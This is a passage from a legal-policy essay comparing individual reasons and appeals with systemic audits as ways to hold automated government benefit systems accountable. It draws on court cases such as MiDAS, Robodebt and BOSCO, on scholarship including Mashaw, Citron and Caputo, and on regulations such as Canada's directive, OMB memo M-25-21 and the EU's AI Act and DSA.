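Kozinski's point about averages is correct, but it applies less well to software with a fixed rule. MiDAS treated every unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, so everyone who was sent one faced the same rule. This should also help people who want to bring a class action. Since *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), they have had to identify a common question whose answer would help to decide everyone's claim at once. Whether the program treated silence as proof of fraud is a better common question than whether hundreds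 of examiners were each careless. But Cahoo's experience shows that automation doesn't guarantee that a court will certify a class.

Class actions became more important in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA*. Federal judges had increasingly barred the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who had not sued. The Court held that judges probably lack this power and should give complete relief only to the plaintiffs. If ten people prove that a federal benefits program uses an unlawful formula, an ordinary injunction would now normally protect only those ten, and the agency could keep using the formula for everyone else until they sued too.

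A class action can still cover everyone affected, as it did in Idaho and Florida, so *CASA* would not have narrowed those orders. The ruling also left open whether courts can cancel a federal agency's rule altogether under the statute that governs agency procedure. And it does not bind state courts applying state law, such as the ones that stopped Arkansas's algorithm. But people with a good case against a federal system must now first spend more time and money arguing over whom they represent.

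### English courts and the full run of cases

English judges developed a test for unfair systems in disputes over asylum. Under fast-track rules, detained asylum seekers had two working days to appeal against a refusal and a few more to prepare for the hearing. In *Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal struck the rules down. Lord Dyson said that a court should consider the full run of cases that go through a system. A few bad decisions do not make a system unfair, because the unfairness has to be inherent in the system. The fast track failed this test because its time limits were too tight for many complicated cases and its safeguards did not reliably move those cases out of the fast track.

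To apply this test to automated decisions, an auditor could estimate how many people in the full run get an unfair result. But the UK Supreme Court discouraged that approach in *R (A)* (2021), a case about police guidance on disclosing sex offenders' records. It held that a policy is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct. A judge should therefore compare what the policy tells officials to do with what the law requires, and not rely on statistics about how often officials get it wrong. The Court accepted that a procedure can still be inherently unfair, as in *Detention Action*, but it did not want judges to strike down policies merely because they create a risk of mistakes.

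This test is useful because every large system makes some unlawful decisions, and judges would otherwise have to decide what error rate is too high, often from disputed figures. It also works well for a program that contains the wrong rule, because the code makes the computer act unlawfully every time. It works badly for a predictive model. If a model wrongly flags 20% of honest claimants, and the official guidance requires staff to check every flag carefully, the guidance may be lawful even though staff never have time to follow it. Claimants might have to rely on discrimination or data-protection law instead.

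Winning a systemic case does not necessarily reopen old decisions either. In *TN (Vietnam)* (2021), a woman who had lost an asylum appeal under an earlier version of the fast-track rules argued that the decision was automatically void because the courts had found those rules unlawful too. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that she had to show that her own appeal had been unfair. After a ruling against a mass decision system, thousands of people might each have to do the same, unless the government agrees to review their cases.

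### How well have courts done?

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued in an essay published in 1978 that courts are bad at problems in which every decision affects many others. He compared such problems to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the rest. Benefit systems pose this kind of problem, since more money for one group may mean less for another. Judges, however, hear only from the two sides in front of them. If Fuller was right, courts should have done badly in cases about benefit systems.

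| System | Lawsuit filed | Disputed practice stopped | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's MiDAS | 2015 | August 2015, by the agency | Compensation approved in January 2024 |
| Idaho's care budgets | January 2012 | 2014, for everyone affected | No fair replacement by November 2025 |
| Arkansas's care hours | January 2017 | May 2018 | New assessment from 2019 |
| Houston's teacher scores | April 2014 | October 2017, by settlement | No dismissals over unverifiable scores |
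| Robodebt | February 2019 | November 2019 | More compensation approved in June 2026 |
| SyRI | March 2018 | February 2020 | Broader data-sharing law in 2024 |
| Universal Credit paydays | 2018 | November 2020 | Officials can move a salary to the right period |

These are well-known cases that mostly succeeded, so they can't show how often systemic challenges fail. They show that courts can stop a faulty system, usually within one to three years of the lawsuit. Much of the harm happened before anyone sued, because the people affected did not know that others had the same problem or could not find a lawyer. Some governments gave in before a judge ruled on the main question, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of journalists, auditors and an agency's own staff.

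Fuller's argument better explains what happened next. Judges could avoid the spider's web as long as they only had to forbid something. Smith did not have to work out how Houston should rate its teachers, and the Dutch court did not have to design a better way to detect fraud. Idaho's judge ordered the state to build a sound replacement, and more than nine years later it had not done so. The court is not entirely to blame, since the state had to write the new system and had resisted the case throughout.

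Courts have also been bad at finding out whether the new system is better than the old one. Winmill's order for regular testing was unusual. Most of the other rulings and settlements banned a practice or compensated people who had lost money, without requiring anyone to measure the error rate afterwards. Looking for recurring faults in individual appeals, as Gelbach and Marcus recommend, would not fully replace that measurement, because a new system may go wrong in ways that the old cases never raised.

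After MiDAS, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency faced another class action, *Saunders*, over benefits claimed since March 2020. Its *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) explains that the agency had ordered people to repay money before it had dealt with their protests or appeals. That is close to what happened to Bauserman. The settlement cost $55 million and covered more than 23,000 people, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

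On 9 November 2026 the agency replaced the computer system it had used since the MiDAS years. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that officials want the new system to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims, and hope it will rebuild public trust. Claimants will soon notice if payments arrive faster, but only another review like the one in 2017 would show whether decisions are more accurate.

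## Should systemic accountability replace individual reasons or accompany them?

Appeals leave most wrong refusals in place, and courts usually stop a faulty system only after it has harmed many people. Some scholars conclude that organisations deciding cases in bulk should answer mainly for how they design, measure and correct the whole process. Others think anyone refused a benefit is owed reasons specific to their own case, however good the statistics are.

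### Three ideas of a just decision

Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) grew out of a study of the US disability programme. The programme's critics wanted quite different things from it, and Mashaw sorted their complaints into three models of justice. Halliday and Scott (2010) summarise these models in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*.

"Bureaucratic rationality" assumes that the legislature has already decided who deserves help. The agency's job is to apply the rules accurately, consistently and cheaply, and an examiner's discretion interferes with that. "Professional treatment" resembles medicine. An official uses expert judgement to match claimants with the help they need, and changes that help if it doesn't work. "Moral judgment" resembles a trial. The official decides what the claimant deserves after giving them a full chance to argue.

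Mashaw found all three attractive but thought each tends to crowd out the others. Suppose two claimants have identical scans of a damaged spine, but one copes with the pain and the other can't. A strict rule based on scans would decide both claims the same way. A bureaucrat might call that consistent, but a good doctor would say the agency had ignored the patient.

Audits suit Mashaw's model of bureaucratic rationality, since an agency can measure accuracy, consistency and cost across a caseload. Reasons and hearings suit his model of moral judgment. Neither does much to show whether a claimant got suitable help, so professional treatment, his third model, may be the easiest to lose when an agency automates. Daly's *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* suggests that people sometimes expect professional treatment and moral judgment even from officials who are neither professionals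 nor judges. An agency that sees its work as data processing may therefore disappoint them. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* adds that the three models deal mainly with how officials make decisions and offer less guidance on how an agency should correct its mistakes or improve.

### Treating software as a rule

Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems both decide individual cases and make general rules, but without the hearings that should go with individual decisions or the public consultation that should go with new rules. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Nobody had announced the rules, so nobody could object beforehand, and a hearing would usually have corrected only one person's claim.

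Citron wanted agencies to test their software, open the code to outsiders and avoid automating policies they had never put to the public. Every system would also keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Inspectors could search these records for faulty rules, and agencies could use them to write detailed letters to claimants, so the audit trail would support both systemic accountability and individual reasons.

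Strandburg applies similar thinking to predictive models. Before using a model, an agency can state what the model predicts, why that is a fair stand-in for the legal test, which data it uses and how staff should weigh the score against other evidence. The agency can also publish how the model performed in testing. A claimants' group with some expertise could challenge any of these choices.

Such a record would not expose every fault. Strandburg describes researchers who trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. In the data, patients with asthma did well, but only because hospitals routinely put them in intensive care. One of the models was simple enough to read, so the researchers noticed that it wrongly treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Their more accurate model had presumably made the same mistake, and perhaps others that nobody could see. A benefits model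 might likewise learn that people with a certain illness soon return to work, even though they recovered because their benefits gave them time for treatment.

### Judging the system instead of the case

Online platforms face the same choice at a much higher volume. The largest ones together restrict content more often in a day than Social Security decides disability claims in a year.

Douek (2023), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that the important decisions in content moderation come before any single post is reviewed, for instance when a company chooses how sensitive its filters are or how many moderators to hire for a language. Douek therefore thinks regulators are wrong to imagine a platform as a court that applies its rules to one post after another. Giving users more rights of appeal would be the obvious reform if platforms worked that way, but an appeal about one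 post doesn't change the earlier choices. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, adds that mistakes are inevitable at the volume platforms handle, so a platform has to decide which errors it would rather make. For example, a stricter filter will remove more threats but also more jokes.

In a reply quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), the law professor Kate Klonick objects that it isn't enough to call some things "systemic" and others not. Her objection is fair, because complaints are also part of the system, and a company may first learn from them that a filter has failed.

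Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, draw on democratic theory to reach a view close to Douek's. They argue that an applicant with a technical explanation of a model has little power over the institution that built it, while a well-funded regulator can demand to know the institution's aims and penalise it for a poor answer. They think the legal debate has given individual explanations too much attention, though they value these explanations when they help an institution justify itself.

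These arguments apply only partly to benefits. A platform can reasonably accept wrongly removing some jokes in order to remove threats. But a statute entitles everyone who meets its test to a disability benefit, so an agency can't excuse one person's wrongful refusal by pointing to another person's correct approval.

### What an error rate leaves unanswered

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, describe an official who refuses someone's benefit claim and, when asked why, describes only the law under which she was appointed and the care she takes to avoid bias. She may have explained fully and honestly why people should trust her in general, but she hasn't treated the claimant as someone capable of understanding and judging the decision. An agency fails claimants in the same way when it explains the design of a model but not its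 result.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that using such models has a moral drawback, which speed or accuracy may sometimes outweigh, but that an agency should not pretend the drawback doesn't exist. They limit the argument to predictions that nobody can check independently, so it would not cover Florida's income rules. They also worry that, over time, if such predictions become common, people will be unable to understand more and more of what government does.

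They also raise a legal problem. If a statute requires an official to determine how dangerous a defendant is before granting bail, evidence that she used a good tool does not explain how she reached her finding about this defendant. The problem is smaller if the legislature has expressly authorised the tool, which they say is rare.

Aziz Huq, another law professor, is less troubled by machine decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in reasons, and finds that none supports it in general. In a passage that Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote, Huq points out that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system, long before it affected anyone. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court if a system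 was badly built.

The experiments on human reviewers support Huq on accuracy, since adding a person to good software often makes its decisions worse. But a right to a human decision is different from a right to reasons. An agency could let software decide and still tell each claimant which fact and rule led to the refusal, and a human official could refuse the same claim without explanation. So Huq's doubts about the need for a human are a poor argument for no longer giving claimants individual reasons.

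### How each can help the other

Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, treat individual reasons and systemic accountability as compatible. They read the GDPR as combining individual rights, which help people understand decisions about themselves, with duties that bring expertise and oversight to the system. The data protection impact assessment links the two. An organisation must carry one out before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, and can draw on that work to explain how the system operates in general, how it treats particular groups and why a particular decision was justified.

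A benefits office assessing its software might find that the software often refuses seasonal workers because there are gaps in their payslips. Its refusal letters could then mention the missing payslips. If hundreds of workers replied that they had sent them, the office would have good reason to check whether the software was losing them. The assessment would have improved the letters, and the replies could reveal a fault that the assessment missed.

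This depends on the office doing the assessment honestly. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish these assessments, so claimants may be unable to compare a letter with what the office knew.

### Caputo's proposal and a model retrained in July

Caputo offers the most detailed plan for making American courts part of this process. To test it, suppose an agency uses a model to decide 100,000 sickness-benefit claims every six months. On 1 July its developers retrain the model with pharmacy records added to the data. The new version treats gaps between prescriptions as signs of recovery. That works well for most people but badly for the 5% of claimants whose conditions come and go, such as some people with multiple sclerosis.

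| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, all claims | 60% | 60% |
| Error rate, all claims | 5% | 4.8% |
| Approval rate, fluctuating conditions | 60% | 42% |
| Error rate, fluctuating conditions | 5% | 20% |
| Eligible people with fluctuating conditions refused | 125 | 950 |

The agency would first have to compile what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier. It would record the model's purpose and its role in decisions, the source of the data, test results, known weaknesses, plans for monitoring and every change to the model. It would also list the officials responsible and any limits that a vendor's contract places on outside checks. The dossier would become part of the record that courts review, so claimants could sue over gaps in it.

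In the example, the dossier's record of changes would show that developers had added pharmacy records. But the dossier might not reveal the harm, depending on how the agency broke down its test results. Caputo wants separate figures for different populations and types of case, but someone has to choose the categories. An agency that broke down its results only by age, sex and race could miss this problem. A multiple sclerosis charity might suggest the right category if it saw the dossier in time.

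The next step is to decide when a changed model needs fresh procedure. Caputo calls the rule for this a "material-model-change trigger" and would base it on whether the change affects outcomes, the factors behind them, particular groups or the model's basic structure. A trigger based on the overall approval rate would miss the July change, because that rate stayed at 60%. The 18-point fall for people with fluctuating conditions should count as material, and so should the new importance of pharmacy records, because claimants need to know to explain a gap in treatment.

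The agency could find both before July by running the old and new models on the same 10,000 past claims. About 500 would involve fluctuating conditions, and the old model would approve about 300 of those and the new one about 210. If staff instead decided 1,000 random claims by hand, as Engstrom and Ho propose, only about 50 would come from this group, and the difference might be mistaken for chance.

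It is less clear what the agency would then have to do. Caputo first describes updating the dossier, giving notice and explaining the expected effects, which would be less work than a full public consultation. But Caputo then argues that if a new model changes the standard people must meet, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the usual procedure for amendments, which often includes such a consultation. For the July model, that procedure could take a year instead of a few weeks. Notice alone seems enough for an ordinary update, but not for one that makes it much harder for a group of sick people to qualify.

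Finally, courts would give "deference to audit". If the agency kept its dossier up to date, tested and monitored the model, and got independent confirmation that it had met the audit standards, judges would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Caputo prefers this to making agencies translate a model's output into conventional reasons, because having to translate it encourages them to invent a good story afterwards. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests missed.

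Suppose an auditor approved the model in March, the agency updated it in July, and someone with multiple sclerosis sues over a refusal in September. If the court presumed that the March audit also covered the July version, the claimant would have to disprove this with figures only the agency holds. The presumption should therefore cover only the version and the types of case that the auditor tested. It should not extend to the claimant's own facts, because even a flawless audit could not show whether this person had stopped treatment.

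The claimant's success could help many others. Caputo would let a court send decisions back without cancelling everything the model had done. In the example, the agency refused 40,000 claims between July and December. It could start by reviewing the 2,900 from people with fluctuating conditions, about a third of which it had wrongly refused. At an hour each, these would occupy one and a half reviewers for a year, compared with 20 for all the refusals.

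Caputo does not want audits to replace letters, and suggests that language models could write the letters and guide people through an appeal, but warns that an agency might design such letters to discourage appeals. In the example, an accurate letter mentioning a three-month gap in prescriptions could prompt a claimant to explain that the illness had been in remission. If dozens of people gave the same explanation in July, the agency could find the fault well before the lawsuit.

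Caputo admits that if auditing costs rise in step with a model's complexity, the dossier will only add paperwork and the proposal will have failed.

### What governments already require

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of the oldest such schemes, treats individual explanations as part of a systemic duty. Since it took effect in 2019, federal departments have had to answer a questionnaire about a system before using it to make or support decisions about people. The answers place the system at one of four levels of impact. Requirements are stricter at the higher levels, where a person must make the final decision and the department must explain each refusal. Departments must also test for bias, monitor results and publish the assessment.

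There is much less evidence of results. In 2024 Canadian researchers had a list of about 300 government uses of automation and AI, but departments had published only about 20 assessments. Many of these tools probably fell outside the directive, because they were old or did not affect decisions about people. But departments largely decide for themselves whether the directive applies, and the immigration department did not publish an assessment for Chinook. The directive is a government policy rather than a statute, so skipping an assessment would probably not be enough to overturn a refusal. Nobody seems to have compared error rates before and after departments complied.

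In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in March 2024 to meet minimum standards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025 it replaced those instructions with memorandum M-25-21, which, as Caputo notes, directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". The new memo keeps much of the systemic requirements. Before using a "high-impact" system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, with a review by someone who did not build it. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and offer people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate.

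The memo dropped several protections its predecessor gave to individuals. It removed detailed duties to look for and reduce discrimination, although the assessment must still consider civil rights. Agencies also no longer have to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, or tell them when AI contributed to a decision against them. Due process still requires notice when a benefit is refused, but the notice need not mention the software, and a right to appeal is less useful to someone who doesn't know that software played a part.

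Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems concerned. The budget office had extended the earlier deadline by up to a year for about 200 uses, which is a discouraging precedent. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce either memo, which is one reason Caputo wants to put the dossier into law.

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They will have to describe who the system affects, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027, so it cannot yet have made any decision more accurate.

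The Digital Services Act is further along. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, hopes that these duties will create a "virtuous loop". The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and auditors failed platforms on some of their duties, so the audits were more than a formality. But some auditors declined to give an opinion on matters the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important ones.

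The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act, over misleading account verification and poor access to advertising records and research data. It had announced provisional findings in July 2024, before the first audits appeared. The fine is therefore better evidence of the value of an active regulator than of the value of audits.

### Seven years to see the code

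Spain's BOSCO case shows what a small organisation can achieve through transparency law. The BOSCO program checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The non-profit Civio found that it was refusing some people who qualified, including some on widows' pensions, and asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council allowed access to other technical documents but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision.

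In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them. The government had cited its intellectual property and the risk that attackers would exploit the code. The judges held that these interests did not justify total secrecy for a program that decides whether people get public help. They linked access to the code with democratic control of public bodies, because citizens need to know how the state uses software to make decisions about their rights.

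The ruling is very useful for a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules. An expert can compare the code with the regulations and find a mistake that affects thousands of people, without any of them having to appeal. Source code would reveal much less about a machine-learning model, because its behaviour depends on what it learned from data. The judgment also didn't give anyone a discount. A letter describing her pension and the rule BOSCO had applied to it would have helped a widow refused in 2018 more.

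### Weak points on both sides

Organisations can capture the audits meant to control them. For years, the veterans' Board reported flattering accuracy rates from its own reviews, and platforms choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns that impact assessments can become self-assessments based on narrow technical measures that make it harder for people to contest the harm they experience. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, raises the concern that companies could treat systemic regulation as a performance. Gillis and Simons acknowledge the risk in oversight more broadly, quoting the political theorist Craig Borowiak's fear that oversight bodies can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses".

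Supporters of audits can reply that appeals also give an agency figures that look respectable while most errors go uncorrected. They can also propose ways to make auditors harder to capture. A regulator could collect a fee from every platform and assign the auditors itself, which would remove much of their incentive to please the client. Caputo would combine an agency's own auditors with inspectors general and a central office for the systems that matter most. Outsiders also need enough data to repeat at least part of the audit, and an organisation that fails it must face some consequence.

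Averages can hide the people a system treats worst, as in the July model, which became more accurate overall while wrongly refusing hundreds of sick people. Measures that count only overpayments hide even more. Auditors can report results for smaller groups, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all. Individual complaints can reveal groups that no auditor thought to check, but they are also unreliable, since a group that rarely complains will stay hidden.

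People with the least time, money and health find individual rights hardest to use. Audits are valuable partly because they can help people who never appeal, but this difficulty is also a reason to improve individual rights. An agency can put the relevant facts in its first letter instead of waiting for a request, pay for independent advice, and reopen similar cases whenever one appeal reveals a fault they share.

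Cost alone should not decide whether systemic accountability replaces individual reasons or accompanies them. A disability benefits agency that can afford only a few audits and short letters should still keep both, because a short letter with the right facts can help a claimant catch mistakes that a large audit would miss.

### What each method can deliver

The table compares how well both methods serve the purposes that judges and scholars give for requiring reasons. The comparison assumes that letters contain facts people can check and that auditors are independent, but these assumptions are often false.

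| Purpose of reasons | Individual reasons and appeals | Measurement, audits and published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helping someone decide whether to challenge a refusal | Strong for mistakes of fact, weak for a hidden fault in the data or code | Little help with one person's facts, but can reveal an unlawful rule or a faulty model |
| Letting a court or appeal body review the decision | Shows the ground for this decision | Shows how the system performs, but not whether this person qualifies |
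| Making decision-makers think carefully | Works on officials who write their own reasons, much less on those who sign a draft | Works on designers and managers if a bad result has consequences for them |
| Treating similar cases alike | Possible only if someone compares reasons across cases | Strong, because auditors can compare thousands of cases or rerun them with one fact changed |
| Respecting the person affected | Gives the person an answer they can understand and dispute | Shows care for claimants in general but gives this person no answer |
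| Earning public confidence | Depends on what people experience and hear from others | Depends on whether outsiders can check the published figures |
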